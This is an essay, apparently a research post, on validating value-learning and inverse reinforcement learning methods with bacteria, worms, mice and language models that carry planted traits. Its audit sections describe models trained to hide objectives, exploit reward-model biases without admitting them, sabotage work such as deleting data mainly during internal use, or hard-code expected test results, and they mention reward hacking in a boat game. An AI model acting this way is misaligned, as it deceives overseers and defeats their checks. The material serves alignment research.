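*Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2022) proposes trained neural networks as a better test system. They resemble brains in ways the methods rely on, such as spreading a computation over many similar units, and researchers can still observe and alter every part. Nobody knows in advance how a trained network does its task, which Lindsay considers an advantage because a researcher who knows the answer can easily credit the method with finding it. The chip study shows how this could happen. Jonas and Kording recognised the clock pattern by comparing the six patterns with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew, and no one has such a list for a brain.

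Without a known answer, Lindsay would have researchers turn the method's result into a hypothesis and test it with a further experiment.

### How E. coli finds sugar

Biologists know in unusual detail how *E. coli* finds food, which is one attraction of Wentworth's proposal to try alignment methods on bacteria. The cell swims by rotating several thin filaments called flagella. When they all turn counterclockwise, it moves in a roughly straight line, called a *run*. Between runs it *tumbles*, stopping to turn in a random direction. According to *Adaptation and Optimal Chemotactic Strategy for E. Coli*, the cell does not control which way it turns and cannot hold a course for long. It therefore cannot steer towards sugar, but it can control when it tumbles.

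As Wentworth explained on AXRP, a bacterium tracks the sugar concentration as it swims. If the concentration is rising, the cell keeps going, and if it is falling, the cell tumbles and tries another direction. Each measurement is very noisy at this scale, so the cell has to follow the trend over time. Runs toward more sugar last longer than runs away from it, so the cell gradually moves up the gradient.

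The cell also needs *adaptation*, which returns its internal signal to a baseline when the concentration stops changing. Suppose the signal is the current concentration minus a remembered one, and the remembered value moves halfway to the current one every second. A cell adapted to a concentration of 10 swims into a region at 14. Its signal is 4 at first, then 2, then 1, and soon almost zero. At a steady 14, the cell tumbles as often as it did at a steady 10. Without adaptation, the high concentration would keep the signal strong, and the cell might run past the sugar.

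### Three preferences that fit the same cell

A bacterium's climb towards sugar is consistent with at least three preferences: for more sugar, for rising sugar, or for growth, with sugar only a means. Its internal signal follows changes in sugar level, so the preference seems to be for rising sugar.

But a reward for rising sugar is almost the same as a reward for sugar. Let c(s) be the concentration in state s, and let each step of delay multiply a reward by 0.9. The reward for a change in concentration can then be split up as

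c(s′) − c(s) = 0.1 c(s′) + [0.9 c(s′) − c(s)].

The part in brackets is potential shaping, with the concentration as the potential, so it does not change which behaviour is best. The rest is one tenth of the reward for sugar. If the walk never ends, a perfect planner behaves the same under both rewards in every dish, so no experiment on its choices could distinguish the two rewards.

The preferences lead to different choices if the cell likes rises but does not mind falls. An experimenter could offer a perfect planner two channels, one with a constant concentration of 10 and one that repeatedly rises through 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, then drops back to 0. A planner that wants sugar would choose the constant channel, because the other averages only 4, while a planner that counts only rises would choose the changing channel, where it gains 8 in every cycle. A real cell follows its run-and-tumble rule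 instead of planning, so its position in the channels would be weaker evidence of its preferences.

A chemical that attracts *E. coli* without feeding it can help distinguish a preference for growth from a preference for the attractant itself. The cells also climb gradients of the amino acid aspartate, and *Adaptation and Optimal Chemotactic Strategy for E. Coli* reports that they visibly collect where α-methyl-aspartate, a close chemical relative of aspartate, is concentrated. They cannot use this substance as food, so a cell that wanted only to grow, and knew this, would have no reason to go there.

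Someone who thinks the cell wants to grow could reply that it mistakes α-methyl-aspartate for food. The same problem arose with the thermostat designer who was wrong about the heater. If an animal can learn, the experimenter can wait to see whether it gives up. But a cell that never corrects its mistake behaves just as it would if it wanted the chemical itself. The difference still matters, because an AI that filled the dish with α-methyl-aspartate would satisfy the cells if they want the chemical but starve them if they want to grow.

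### A reward for an alga

Studies of bacterial tracks usually infer a rule of movement without attributing wants to the bacteria. *Inferring models of bacterial dynamics toward point sources* (2016), for example, cites work by Masson and colleagues that inferred the cell's molecular response from its trajectories.

The closest study to an inferred preference for a single cell concerns *Chlamydomonas*, an alga that swims towards light. Tang, Sergeant-Perthuis and Colliaux (2026), in *Implementation of reinforcement learning in chemical reaction networks*, applied IRL to 30 recorded trajectories. In their model the cell cannot sense its direction fully, because light straight ahead and light straight behind give it nearly the same reading. At each step it runs or tumbles, and it values the two actions by

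value = expected reward for facing the light + λ × expected information about its direction.

The constant λ measures how much weight the cell gives to information. On this account, tumbling is useful because it turns the cell to an angle from which it can detect where the light is.

Tang and colleagues compared their model with one that has no reward, in which the cell tumbles more often the further it is from facing the light. Both models reproduced the recorded distribution of directions about equally well, which gives little reason to think that the alga wants anything. The comparison somewhat favours the model with a reward, because its cell uses only what it could sense, while the cell in the other model uses the exact angle to the light. The method also assigned rewards only to five angles between the cell and the light, so it could not have discovered that the alga wants energy and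 uses light to get it. The study shows that a preference for light and information can describe the tracks, but it falls well short of validating the inference that the alga has this preference.

### Fed and starved worms

The experiment on *C. elegans* comes much closer to a real test. For *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning* (2018), Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues raised worms at 20°C, some with food and some without. They put 80 to 150 worms at a time on a food-free plate that was warm at one end and cool at the other, and tracked them for an hour. Each plate covered 14 to 20°C, 17 to 23°C or 20 to 26°C.

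They described a worm's state by its temperature and how fast that temperature was changing. They left out its position on the plate, because a worm has no map. They also needed a model of how a worm moves when it exerts no control, and assumed that it would carry on as before with some random variation. The worm's planner then follows the rule

π(s′ | s) ∝ P(s′ | s) exp(v(s′)),

where P is the probability of drifting from state s to state s′, and v is the total future reward the worm can expect from s′, minus the cost of resisting the drift. If a worm would drift into either of two states equally often, and v is higher by 1 in one of them, it enters that state about 2.7 times as often as the other.

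The researchers looked for the v that made the recorded tracks most probable, with a penalty for abrupt differences between neighbouring states. The reward for a state follows from v by subtracting the logarithm of the average of exp(v) over the states that drifting leads to. This calculation gives a definite reward only because Yamaguchi and colleagues supplied the planner. They then repeated the inference on worms in which they or others had genetically destroyed one type of sensory neuron:

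| Worms | Where they went | Inferred strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Fed | Gathered near 20°C | Seek 20°C, favouring warming when below it and cooling when above it |
| Starved | Spread through the cooler region | Avoid 20°C, without using the rate of change |
| Without ASI neurons | Gathered near 20°C | Similar to fed worms |
| Without AWC neurons | Gathered near 20°C | Similar to fed worms |
| Without AFD neurons | Moved towards the cold | Prefer lower temperatures, without using the rate of change |

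The result for the AFD neurons is the best evidence in the study. Earlier recordings had shown that these neurons respond to changes in temperature, and in worms without them, the inferred strategy no longer depended on such changes. The calculation used only the worms' tracks, so this agreement with the recordings was not guaranteed. The match is weaker for the AWC neurons, which also sense temperature changes, because their absence had no apparent effect on the inferred strategy.

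In Yamaguchi and colleagues' recovery test on artificial worms, the penalty for abrupt differences cut the error by 88%. Including the rate of change improved predictions of fed worms' movements in data held back from the fit. As a negative control, the researchers scrambled the temperature records in 1,000 ways that kept their smoothness, and the patterns found in the fed worms were much weaker in the scrambled records.

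Yamaguchi and colleagues also found with this method that worms tend to move along lines of constant temperature. Biologists had already seen worms do this by circling on plates with ring-shaped gradients, but Yamaguchi and colleagues used only straight gradients. This is a modest success at transferring a result between environments, although they knew what to look for. A stricter test would be to fit the model to data from the two cooler plates and predict how worms behave on the warmest.

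These checks support the account of how the worms navigate better than the claim that the method found what the worms want. Beating scrambled records rules out aimless wandering but not a simple reflex. Yamaguchi and colleagues themselves compare the fed worms' strategy to a controller that reacts to an error and to how fast the error is changing, which an engineer could build into a thermostat. *Olfactory learning alters navigation strategies and behavioral variability in C. elegans* (2023) uses rules like these for sharp turns and gradual steering to model worms moving towards an odour, without needing a reward. None of these studies has shown that a reward predicts the worms' movements better than such rules. Rawat and Rust recall that Ng and Russell hoped a reward would be a more "parsimonious description of behavior" than a policy, and the reward inferred for the worms may be only a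 shorter description of what they do.

The difference between fed and starved worms raises another doubt. Both groups grew up at 20°C, but only the worms that had found food there sought that temperature. Fed worms may therefore want food and treat 20°C as a sign of it. The method could not infer this, because the states it considered included temperature but not food. An AI that acted on the inferred reward would keep worms at 20°C even when they were hungry. To test this explanation, an experimenter could put food at 23°C, let the worms find it, and see whether they still return to 20°C.

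### Thirsty mice in the dark

An experimenter can at least create a need in mice, such as thirst. In an experiment that several IRL papers have reanalysed, two groups of ten mice explored a dark labyrinth with 127 junctions and end points for seven hours. One group had been kept short of water, and a single port in the labyrinth gave a drink at most once every 90 seconds. A method that found no interest in water among the thirsty mice would clearly have failed.

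*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) assumes that a mouse switches between several rewards. For mice deprived of water, it inferred one policy that leads directly to the water and another that leads back to the entrance and stays there. The researchers named these "thirsty" and "tired". The water deprivation supports the first name independently of the model, but there is no comparable evidence for the second.

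A newer model, the *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026), finds a similar return to the entrance in this labyrinth, which its designers call "homing". The model's fit does not settle whether the mice want to go home or to rest, which are different needs. The designers chose three intentions partly because they already knew of two, seeking water and going home. They report a score of −0.65 on held-back data, against −0.73 for an earlier method. If these are averages per move, the new model gave a typical move a probability of about 52% instead of 48%. That is a real improvement, but a model can predict a mouse's turns better without explaining its wants any better.

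*Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared the rewards it inferred for mice with their dopamine levels. Dopamine is a chemical messenger that carries signals related to reward, and researchers recorded it while the mice wandered around an arena with no explicit rewards. The correlation was around 0.3, so inferred reward accounts for about 9% of the variation in dopamine. Even a perfect method might not get a correlation near 1, since many neuroscientists think dopamine reflects the difference between expected and actual reward. However, a weak correlation could also arise if both inferred reward and dopamine follow how active the mouse is. The result is encouraging, but it would be more convincing if inferred reward predicted dopamine better than movement alone did.

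Other recent work starts with systems where the answer is known. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) tested its method on simulated agents with known rewards, in a gridworld and a lunar landing game, before applying it to mice. Such tests can reveal a broken algorithm, but success in them may not carry over to mice, which may not plan as the simulated agents do.

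*Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior* (Jha, Shi and colleagues, 2026) applied IRL to mice hunting crickets and to mice learning a labyrinth with cues. Its models allow an animal's rewards to switch within a trial or change gradually with experience. The models predicted held-out actions and generated long stretches of behaviour that reproduced key features of the animals' performance. Generating long stretches is a harder test than predicting one turn at a time, because small errors can build up. But the models generated behaviour only in the same kinds of task they were fitted to, where a good model of habits could also do well.

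To separate habit from preference in the labyrinth, an experimenter could let a thirsty mouse explore all of it, then block the direct route to the water. A model of habitual turns predicts that the mouse will keep returning to the barrier, while a model with a reward for water predicts that it will take another route if one exists and otherwise stop trying. The experimenter could also let the mouse drink its fill beforehand, which should make the intention called "thirsty" almost disappear.

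## Language models trained to have a known preference

Researchers can come close to writing a preference into a language model by training a finished model further until it favours Italian food, for example. They cannot do this to a mouse's brain, although they can make the mouse thirsty. They then ask someone who knows nothing about the extra training to work out what the model prefers. A language model is much harder to understand than the agent in the corridor, because it has a billion or more adjustable numbers, called weights, and nobody can read its behaviour off them. But the researchers know one thing the model favours because they trained it to.

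AI researchers call such a model a *model organism*, after the flies and mice that biologists study. They mostly use it to test *alignment audits*, which are investigations into whether an apparently well-behaved AI system has hidden aims. An audit can test whether a model has such an aim or identify what the aim is, which is what value learning needs to do. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) points out that simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity can only detect whether the model has a hidden aim.

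### How researchers plant a preference and test for it

There are several ways to plant a preference for Italian food:

- With *example answers*, researchers write conversations in which someone asks what to cook and the assistant suggests risotto, then train the model to give the same answers.
- With *synthetic documents*, they have another AI write news articles, advertisements and reports that describe or imply the preference, then train the model to predict this text.
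- With *preference pairs*, they collect two answers to the same question, only one of which recommends risotto. A procedure such as *direct preference optimisation* (DPO) then makes the risotto answer more likely relative to the other.

Models can learn a behaviour from synthetic documents that describe it without demonstrating it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained models on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations that had found a particular trait in an assistant called PRISM-4. When the researchers then told a model that it was PRISM-4, it showed the trait.

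The next step is to confirm the ground truth by asking the trained model relevant questions and comparing its answers with the original model's. The questions have to cover the settings where the trained behavior appears. For example, Anthropic, an AI company, trained three versions of an internal model to sabotage the company's work, such as by deleting data, and they generally did so only when the company was using them internally.

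In a blind test, an auditor receives the model without being told which trait it was trained to have. The auditor investigates with a fixed set of tools and limited time, then describes the suspected trait. A judge who knows the answer grades the description. AI systems often serve as both auditor and judge.

An auditor who knows what to look for has an easier task. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an AI agent that receives a description of a behaviour and writes a test for it. In 88% of runs, the agent's test distinguished models with the behaviour from controls without it.

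### A hidden objective and four teams

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues established the format for blind tests in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). The objective they planted concerned *reward models*, programs that score an assistant's answers during training in place of human raters. A reward model can be biased and give high scores to things people do not want.

*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how the original researchers gave a model the hidden objective by training it on documents about 52 supposed reward-model biases, then training it to exploit many of them without admitting it. A model trained this way might write that July has 31.0 days, or end an answer about photosynthesis by recommending a film. Each habit looks odd on its own, but all serve the hidden objective of scoring well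 with the reward model.

Four human teams investigated the model without knowing the objective. According to Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, three of them found it. This is encouraging, but three successes in four attempts are consistent with a true success rate of about 20% to 99%. The tools used in the game included *sparse autoencoders*, which break a model's internal activity into features that researchers can often label. Marks and colleagues also had the model write in roles other than the assistant's, and in one such role it revealed something about the biases in 11.4% of samples.

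The teams could not play again to narrow that range because they now knew the answer, so Anthropic had AI agents play the same game many times. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, often failing because it fixated on an early idea. When many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Winning depended mainly on interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, and a tool for searching its training data. Anthropic had also used this game while developing the agents, so the figures may overstate how well the agents would do on a new game.

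It is also possible that the model has no objective and has only learned a long list of habits. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues examined this with a copy of the test model built from the openly available Llama 3.3 70B. They removed five of the biases from the preference pairs, and the trained model still exploited those five. When they trained with example answers instead of preference pairs, the model did not exploit them.

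This resembles extending the corridor to see whether a walker still heads for cell 5. It is good evidence that the model did not just learn a list of separately trained habits. But the documents had already described the five biases, so the model may have learned to act out whatever the documents describe rather than to aim for high scores.

### Fifty-six models and an automated auditor

A single test model cannot show whether a method works in general. *AuditBench* provides 56 models, also built from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, ranging from flattery to a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues trained two models on example answers and two on synthetic documents. They then gave each model one of two kinds of further training to make it less likely to admit the behaviour when asked.

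An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. This rule is generous, because an auditor of a real system would not have a judge to pick out the right guess.

With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%, using a second AI to write many varied openings that the model under test continued as plain text. Tools that examined the model's internal activity helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models and lowered it on some of the harder ones.

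How the researchers trained a model mattered as much as which tool the agent used. Averaged over tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents, the easiest group, and in 22.2% of runs on models trained on example answers, the hardest group.

The agent sometimes missed the trait even when it had the evidence. One model hard-coded expected test results into its programs instead of solving the problems. A sparse autoencoder showed features related to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Another model grew more cheerful as a conversation went on. The agent had summaries that described this directly, but mistook it for flattery. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues call this the *tool-to-agent gap*. An inference method can fail in the same way if it has informative data but never considers the right hypothesis.

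Comparing groups of models in *AuditBench* is hard, though, because the models do not all show their traits equally strongly. A model that flatters everyone is easier to catch than one that flatters occasionally, and this could explain some of the gap between 51.3% and 22.2%.

### The same trait planted in seven ways

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, removed most of this difference. They planted three harmless traits in small models with about a billion weights each:

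- belief in eight false facts about baking cakes, such as that the oven should be at 450°F
- a preference for Italian dishes when the subject is food
- a habit of mentioning submarines when the subject is military.

Six of their seven training methods start from a finished model and train it on example answers, synthetic documents or preference pairs, alone or mixed half and half with unrelated data. The seventh, which they call *integrated* training, is more realistic. It relies on OLMo, a model whose makers have published all of its training data. The researchers repeated one stage of OLMo's original training, which uses about 378,000 preference pairs, after changing or adding some pairs to carry the trait. These pairs always made up less than 2.5% of the total.

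Combining three traits, seven methods and two base models (OLMo and Google's Gemma) gives 42 test models. Another 19 models repeat part of the experiment with the training data in a different order or from a different source, for a total of 61.

For each trait, the researchers adjusted the amount and speed of training until every version showed it about equally often. Most versions had rates within 6 percentage points of the integrated version's. On average, the models showed the trait in 0.14% of unrelated conversations. The researchers also used an AI reader to guess the trait from answers to unrelated questions. It guessed correctly too often for the submarine models trained with documents, so the researchers left those out of the main results.

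They then applied four detection methods, each of which compares the trained model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while processing text, with those of an earlier version without the trait:

- An *activation oracle* is a second language model trained to describe activations in words, and an AI investigator guesses the trait from its descriptions.
- *Activation steering* adds an amplified copy of the average difference back into the model as it writes, and an investigator looks for what has become exaggerated.
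- The *logit lens* translates the difference at one layer of the model directly into words, and its score is the share of probability that falls on words related to the trait.
- The *Jacobian lens* does the same after correcting for the way the model's internal code changes between layers.

The first two are blind tests. For the two lenses, the judge already knows the trait and only has to recognise related words, so a high score does not show that an auditor would have guessed the trait.

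The logit lens gave these results for OLMo and submarines:

| How the researchers planted the trait | Military answers that mention submarines | Probability on related words |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated training | 80.5% | 3% |
| Preference pairs, mixed with other data | 77.5% | 10% |
| Preference pairs alone | 74.9% | 21% |
| Example answers, mixed with other data | 76.6% | 16% |
| Example answers alone | 75.2% | 69% |

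The original model mentioned submarines in 20.7% of such answers. All five trained versions mention them much more often, at similar rates, but the trait is about 20 times more visible with the logit lens in one version than in another. Someone who tested the lens on only one version might therefore have judged it excellent or given up on it, depending on the version.

The ranking of the training methods changed from one trait to another, and sometimes between OLMo and Gemma. Earlier work had found that mixing in unrelated data reliably made traits harder to detect. For activation oracles on OLMo, Szablewski and colleagues found that mixing clearly lowered success in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four. Submarine models trained on newly generated questions and answers were harder to read than those based on an existing dataset.

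Chance does not seem to explain the results. The scores changed little when the researchers retrained the cake models with the same data in a different order. They ran this check only on the cake facts, which were hard to detect in most versions anyway, so it is weaker than it would have been for submarines.

### Why realistic training made traits harder to find

Integrated training was the most consistent exception to the lack of a ranking. For activation oracles and steering, it produced essentially the hardest or second-hardest version to read for every trait and both base models. (The logit lens gave a different result for Italian food.)

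A likely reason is how concentrated the training is. Training a finished model on a few hundred or a few thousand examples about submarines produces a change that is almost entirely about submarines. Traces of that change can appear in the activations even when the model is writing a bedtime story. In integrated training, fewer than one pair in 40 concerns the trait, and the model learns it along with much else, so the trait may leave no separate trace to detect. Szablewski and colleagues expect traits that enter even earlier in training to be harder still to detect, but they did not test this.

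The researchers also made 96 models by *distillation*, in which a "student" model learns from a "teacher" model's answers. Each student began as a clean copy of the other base model, so OLMo students learned from Gemma teachers and Gemma students learned from OLMo teachers. The researchers again tried to match how often student and teacher showed the trait. Activation oracles identified the trait in 41.1% of attempts on the directly trained models and in 16.3% of attempts on their students.

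The rate depended heavily on how the teacher had been trained. It was 28.9% for students whose teachers had learned from example answers, 21.7% for documents, and 5.6% for preference pairs. The researchers also estimated how often a judge for one trait wrongly passed guesses about models with a different trait, and the highest estimate was 6.4%. False alarms therefore cannot explain much of the two higher rates, but the 5.6% rate is close to the level where success is hard to distinguish from error.

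Szablewski and colleagues suggest that directly trained models are easy to read partly because their training data have an unnatural style. A student trains only on the teacher's answers, which mention submarines in otherwise normal prose.

However, distillation did not always have this effect. Activation oracles did well on the students of teachers that showed a trait only because they were following written instructions. But these teachers, and some of their students, also showed the trait more often in unrelated conversations, which could be why it was easier to find.

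The study used small models with harmless traits, and larger models with dangerous ones may give different results. It also changed only one stage of training, so "realistic" here means closer to the way a trait might arise by itself, though nobody knows in detail how that happens. The main conclusion is less affected by these limits. If the same trait at the same strength can be easy or hard to find depending on how the model was trained, then a detection rate measured on models made in one way depends on those models as much as on the detection method.

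### Checks on the test model

Planting a trait can also damage the model. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) gives the example of a model with a hidden rule for deciding whether to buy a car. Its training had rewarded only one-word answers, so when an auditor asked for its reasons, it gave none. The auditor's failure is weak evidence about models that can still explain themselves.

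They propose comparing every test model with the original in several ways:

1. The planted behaviour should appear when its trigger is present and not otherwise.
2. The model should keep its general knowledge and its ability to hold a conversation.
3. A judge should be unable to tell its step-by-step reasoning from the original model's.
4. Its activations on unrelated text should not give the trait away.

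Wang and colleagues applied these checks to 80 of the car-buying models. On a scale where the original model scores 100%, these models scored 85.7% for conversation quality and only 46.7% for the naturalness of their reasoning. Retraining with preference pairs restored much of the lost quality. The logit lens, one of nine tools they tried, improved most on the models that recovered most.

They found a similar pattern in 19 models from the *Lottery*. The logit lens revealed more about a model's trait when the model had kept more of its general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. So a planting method can make a trait hard to find by blending it into the model's other behaviour or by damaging the model, and the test is hard for a good reason only in the first case.

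The relationship was less regular in a new set of models with medical biases. One bias was to choose lower doses for Asian patients, another to diagnose women with rheumatoid arthritis. Wang and colleagues audited 163 of these models. Among those biased by race, the Jacobian lens revealed more in the models that had kept more medical knowledge (a correlation of 0.49). Among those biased by gender, it revealed less in the models that had kept better conversation quality (−0.40). The checks are therefore useful for rejecting damaged models, but a tester cannot predict from a good score whether the trait will be easy or hard to find.

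Wang and colleagues recommend preference pairs over example answers, and advise against mixing in general conversations, which made the reasoning less natural in all six of their comparisons. They also recommend averaging the trained model's weights with the original's:

new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × trained weights.

One model with an age bias showed the bias about as often as before at q = 0.8. The bias fell below the required level only when q was 0.6 or less. As q fell, medical accuracy rose from 82% to 97% of the original's level.

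Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their results are correlations and do not show that changing a score would change how easy a trait is to find. The scores are also only stand-ins for realism, so test models trained to score well could pass every check and still be unlike any that would arise in practice.

### One planted trait and a whole set of preferences

All of these studies measure whether someone can find a trait that the researchers planted. A value-learning method has to infer much more, starting with whether the trait is a preference. Of the three traits in the *Lottery*, only the liking for Italian food is clearly a preference. A model that recommends a 450°F oven might have a false belief about ovens or might prefer burnt cakes, and an AI trying to help it would need to know which. The activation oracles' score does not depend on this distinction. Half of the score comes from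 a judge who checks only whether the guess names the right topic.

The tests also do not ask for the strength of a preference, which matters as soon as preferences conflict. A rough estimate is possible with the kind of planner that Yamaguchi and colleagues used for worms. Suppose the trained model keeps the original model's habits, except that a reward makes one kind of answer more likely relative to the rest. If p is the original share of such answers and p′ the new one, the reward is

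log[p′/(1 − p′)] − log[p/(1 − p)].

With integrated training, OLMo's share of food answers that favour Italian cuisine rose from 3.0% to 11.5%, which gives a reward of 1.4. For submarines, the share rose from 20.7% to 80.5%, which gives a reward of 2.8. An auditor who reports "it likes Italian food" has identified the trait but missed that it is mild, since nearly nine in ten of the model's food answers do not show it.

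This calculation, like the four detection methods in the *Lottery*, needs an earlier version of the model for comparison. The comparison shows what the training changed, because anything both versions favour, such as polite answers or familiar recipes, cancels out. Szablewski and colleagues found that activation oracles and the logit lens generally did worse without the earlier version, and many real models have no suitable earlier version.

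The answer key is also incomplete, because Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues did not remove the quirks that Llama had before they trained it. The judge checks only for the planted trait, so an auditor who correctly reports one of those earlier quirks instead fails the test.

Researchers could come closer to testing value learning by training models to have two competing preferences. They might train one model to recommend the Italian dish unless it costs over $5 more than the alternative, then train a second model with a limit of $10. A method that reports "likes Italian food, dislikes high prices" for both would have identified both preferences, but its report would not predict which dish each model recommends when the Italian one costs $7 more.

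## Which results carry over to more complex agents

Even if a method correctly predicted the recommendation at $7, it would have done so only for language models trained to weigh cuisine against price. Whether it would also work on people depends on which features of those models it relied on.

Some results rely on very few features of the system studied. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone cannot reveal how an agent plans. Their theorem covers any behaviour, so it applies to people. The theorem about potential shaping covers only agents that add up discounted rewards, which people may not do. Readers can check whether another system meets the assumptions stated in a proof, but with an experiment, researchers have to work out which features of the system produced the result.

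### Rats, mice and the extrapolator's circle

Biologists have the same problem with laboratory animals. Aflatoxins, poisons that some moulds produce, cause cancer in rats, but researchers did not find this effect in mice. Nobody could ethically feed aflatoxins to people to find out whether they respond more like rats or mice. People exposed to aflatoxins did have more liver cancer, but many also had hepatitis B, which causes liver cancer too.

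The philosopher Daniel Steel's 2008 book *Across the Boundaries* describes an approach he calls simple induction, which assumes that a result carries over unless there is a reason to think otherwise. Trott objects in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* that this makes extrapolation easiest to justify when researchers know least, because they then know of no differences between the systems.

A more careful researcher would first check that the animal resembles people in the ways that matter. But to know that rats and people respond to aflatoxin in the same way, the researcher seems to need to know already how people respond, which would make the rat study unnecessary. Steel calls this problem the *extrapolator's circle*.

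Steel's answer is *comparative process tracing*. Researchers work out the steps from cause to effect in the animal, then compare the animal with people only at the steps where an important difference is likely. A late step that every effect must pass through is especially useful to compare, because any earlier difference that matters will show up there.

Rats, mice and people all begin to break down aflatoxin in a similar way. Mice then neutralise the product very effectively, but rats and people do not. In rats, the product binds to DNA and causes a particular mutation, which biologists also found in human cells in the laboratory. They could therefore conclude, without tracing the whole process in people, that the rat was a better model than the mouse. *Extrapolation, Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing* (2022) considers this kind of comparison the best account of extrapolation so far,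 but suggests that some extrapolation may work without it.

Researchers could use the same approach in value learning. Suppose a method assumes Boltzmann choice and has recovered the rewards that researchers gave to simulated agents. The method depends on how the error rate changes with the stakes, not on whether neurons or code produce the choices. A researcher can test this in people without knowing most of what they want, by letting them choose between two jars of coins and keep the one they pick. If they pick the more valuable jar 73% of the time when the difference is $1, the Boltzmann formula predicts 88% for $2 and 95% for $3. If the rate stays at 73%, the method's success on simulated agents is little evidence that it would work on people. Rates that match the predictions would be encouraging, but mainly for similar choices, since people may make different mistakes about careers than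 about coins.

*Extrapolation of causal effects* (Khosrowi, 2019) distinguishes three levels at which populations can differ. In value learning, a person might face different circumstances from the simulated agent, respond more or less strongly to the same circumstances, or have a different structure, such as goals that change. Adjusting for different circumstances helps little if the structure also differs.

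He also argues that process tracing is less helpful for predicting the effects of something new. In the aflatoxin case, people had already eaten the poison and some had developed cancer. But suppose a charity knows that free bed nets reduced malaria in one region and wants to predict their effect in another, where nobody has nets. Existing data from the second region cannot show whether people there would sleep under the nets or fish with them.

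Value learning often requires this kind of prediction, because an AI may create options that nobody has faced. As a partial remedy, Khosrowi proposes asking people what they would do, which isn't possible with bacteria. But he warns that people may be overconfident, fail to foresee the effects, or answer strategically.

### Two tests that cover infinitely many environments

*Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) proves that, under strict assumptions, a very small test can guarantee good behaviour in an infinite number of environments. The tester already knows the right reward and is checking whether a robot shares it. The paper calls the robot *ε-value aligned* if its regret, measured by the tester's reward, is at most ε from every starting state.

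Suppose the robot cleans kitchens. The tester's reward for each step is 1 if the kitchen is spotless, 0.6 if it is tidy and 0 if it is flooded. The tester builds two artificial environments. In both, a robot in a tidy kitchen can leave it tidy forever or take a gamble that makes it either spotless forever or flooded forever. The chance that the gamble makes the kitchen spotless is 55% in the first environment and 65% in the second.

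A robot that shares the tester's reward declines the first gamble and accepts the second. If a robot does this, and its own rewards also run from 0 to 1, it must value a tidy kitchen between 0.55 and 0.65. A robot that preferred floods to spotless kitchens could not pass, because it would find the second gamble worse than the first. The tester can include any number of other states in the same two environments, each with its own odds, and read the robot's choices for all of them from its policy.

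The two environments are enough because a nearly correct reward leads to nearly correct behaviour everywhere. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward of 1 on every step is worth 10 in total. An error of at most 0.05 per step can make the robot undervalue the best plan by at most 0.5 and overvalue its own plan by at most 0.5, so it loses at most 1, whatever actions are available and wherever they lead. To guarantee a loss of at most ε, the error per step must be no more than ε(1 − γ)/2. With γ = 0.99, the same error of 0.05 would allow a loss of 10 out of a possible 100, so the tester has to set the odds for the highest γ the guarantee should cover.

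Learning an unknown reward this way takes more environments as the number of states or the required precision grows. Two are enough for Brown and colleagues because their tester only has to check a reward that is already known.

The proof does not work for a robot that is indifferent to everything. It rescales the robot's rewards to run from 0 to 1 by dividing by the difference between the highest and lowest, which is zero for such a robot. An indifferent robot could make the right choices in both tests and then do anything elsewhere. The theorem must therefore also assume that the robot prefers some outcomes to others.

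The other assumptions are also difficult to meet outside a simulation:

| Assumption | Problem with people or large models |
|---|---|
| The tester can give every state a number | People can compare outcomes but cannot write such a list |
| The robot acts perfectly for one fixed reward | People make systematic errors, and a large model may have no single reward |
| Tester and robot use the same set of states | New technology creates situations that nobody listed |
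| The tester can build any environment | Nobody can keep a real kitchen flooded forever, and a model may recognise an artificial test |
| The tester sees the whole policy | With a large model, the tester usually sees only samples of behaviour |

Brown and colleagues explain that assuming the robot is rational lets a tester extrapolate from its behaviour in a test to new situations. They prove that without this assumption, a tester who sees only samples of the robot's actions cannot verify exact alignment from any finite number of samples. For example, a robot that chooses wrongly one time in 100 has a 37% chance of passing 100 tests. Anthropic trained models to sabotage its work mainly when it was using them internally, and those models could pass a much longer test in any other setting.

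Brown and colleagues also tried a version for testers who can only compare outcomes. In a driving simulation, they collected a tester's preferences between pairs of drives and turned them into a short exam for other agents. When the tester was a simulated person with a hidden reward, the best exams classified agents with 100% accuracy, and one needed only six questions. In an initial pilot with preferences from real people, accuracy was 72%. The pilot cannot show why accuracy dropped, but the perfect result with a simulated tester did not carry over to real people.

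### When a small world hides a wrong reward

A wrong reward can also pass a test because the agent has no opportunity to do harm. Charlie Steiner, who commented on the bacteria exercise, gives the example of Breakout, an Atari game in which the player knocks out bricks with a ball. An AI trained to maximise the score plays very well. The score is not exactly what people want, because bricks further back earn more points and the AI favours them even when a person would rather finish quickly. But an AI that can only move a paddle can't do anything much worse.

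Other small games do contain a harmful option. OpenAI trained an AI to maximise its score in the boat-racing game Coast Runners. The AI learned to circle through the same three power-ups, crashing and catching fire, and never finished the race.

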